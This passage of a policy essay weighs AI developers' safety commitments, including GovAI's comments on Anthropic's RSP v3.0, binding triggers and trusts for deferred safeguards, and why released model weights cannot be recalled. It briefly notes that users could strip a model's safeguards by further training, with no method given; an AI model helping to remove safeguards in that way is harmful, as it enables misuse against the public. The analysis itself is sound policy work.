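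In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI policy research group, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It seems right about honesty, since a false promise may stop governments and customers from protecting themselves. But a borrower who admits being unable to repay still owes the money. Likewise, a company that justified building more dangerous models by promising safeguards later loses that justification if it cancels the promise.

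A company could strengthen its promise by letting an outside body decide whether a model has reached the threshold. It could also agree that any looser wording of the promise will apply only to models it has not yet started to train. These measures would not prevent every failure, but they would make it harder for the company to move the threshold just as a valuable model reaches it.

### Whether the release meets the conditions

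The staff in the release case expect a remedy within six years, but nothing obliges anyone to act when that date arrives. They could instead commit to acting when a specific event occurs, such as criminals sharing a version of the model adapted for attacks. This would be a better trigger than the first serious attack that uses the model, because attackers might hide the model's role and somebody would already have been hurt.

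The company could meet the second condition by signing a contract, enforceable by hospitals or a government, to build the later defence. It could meet the third by paying the £5 million it saves into a trust that its future managers cannot access. The staff have proposed neither step.

No arrangement would meet the fourth. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could withdraw a model or delete its weights as a fallback, because it held the only copies it knew of. In the same policy, it warned that a model might be unable to pass its misuse tests if the developer released the weights, since users could probably remove the safeguards by further training. A developer that has published its weights cannot recall them when the trigger is met, however clear the trigger is and however much money the developer has saved.

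The staff could rightly reply that they are keeping a different option open, building the defence, and the trust would help. But they would be giving up the safeguard and hoping that something else will serve the same purpose, although they describe their plan as leaving the safeguard until later.

The developer could instead postpone releasing the weights until an independent tester has confirmed either that the safeguard works or that the defence is in place wherever people need it. If the tester is slow or the money runs out, the release is delayed, but nobody loses any protection.
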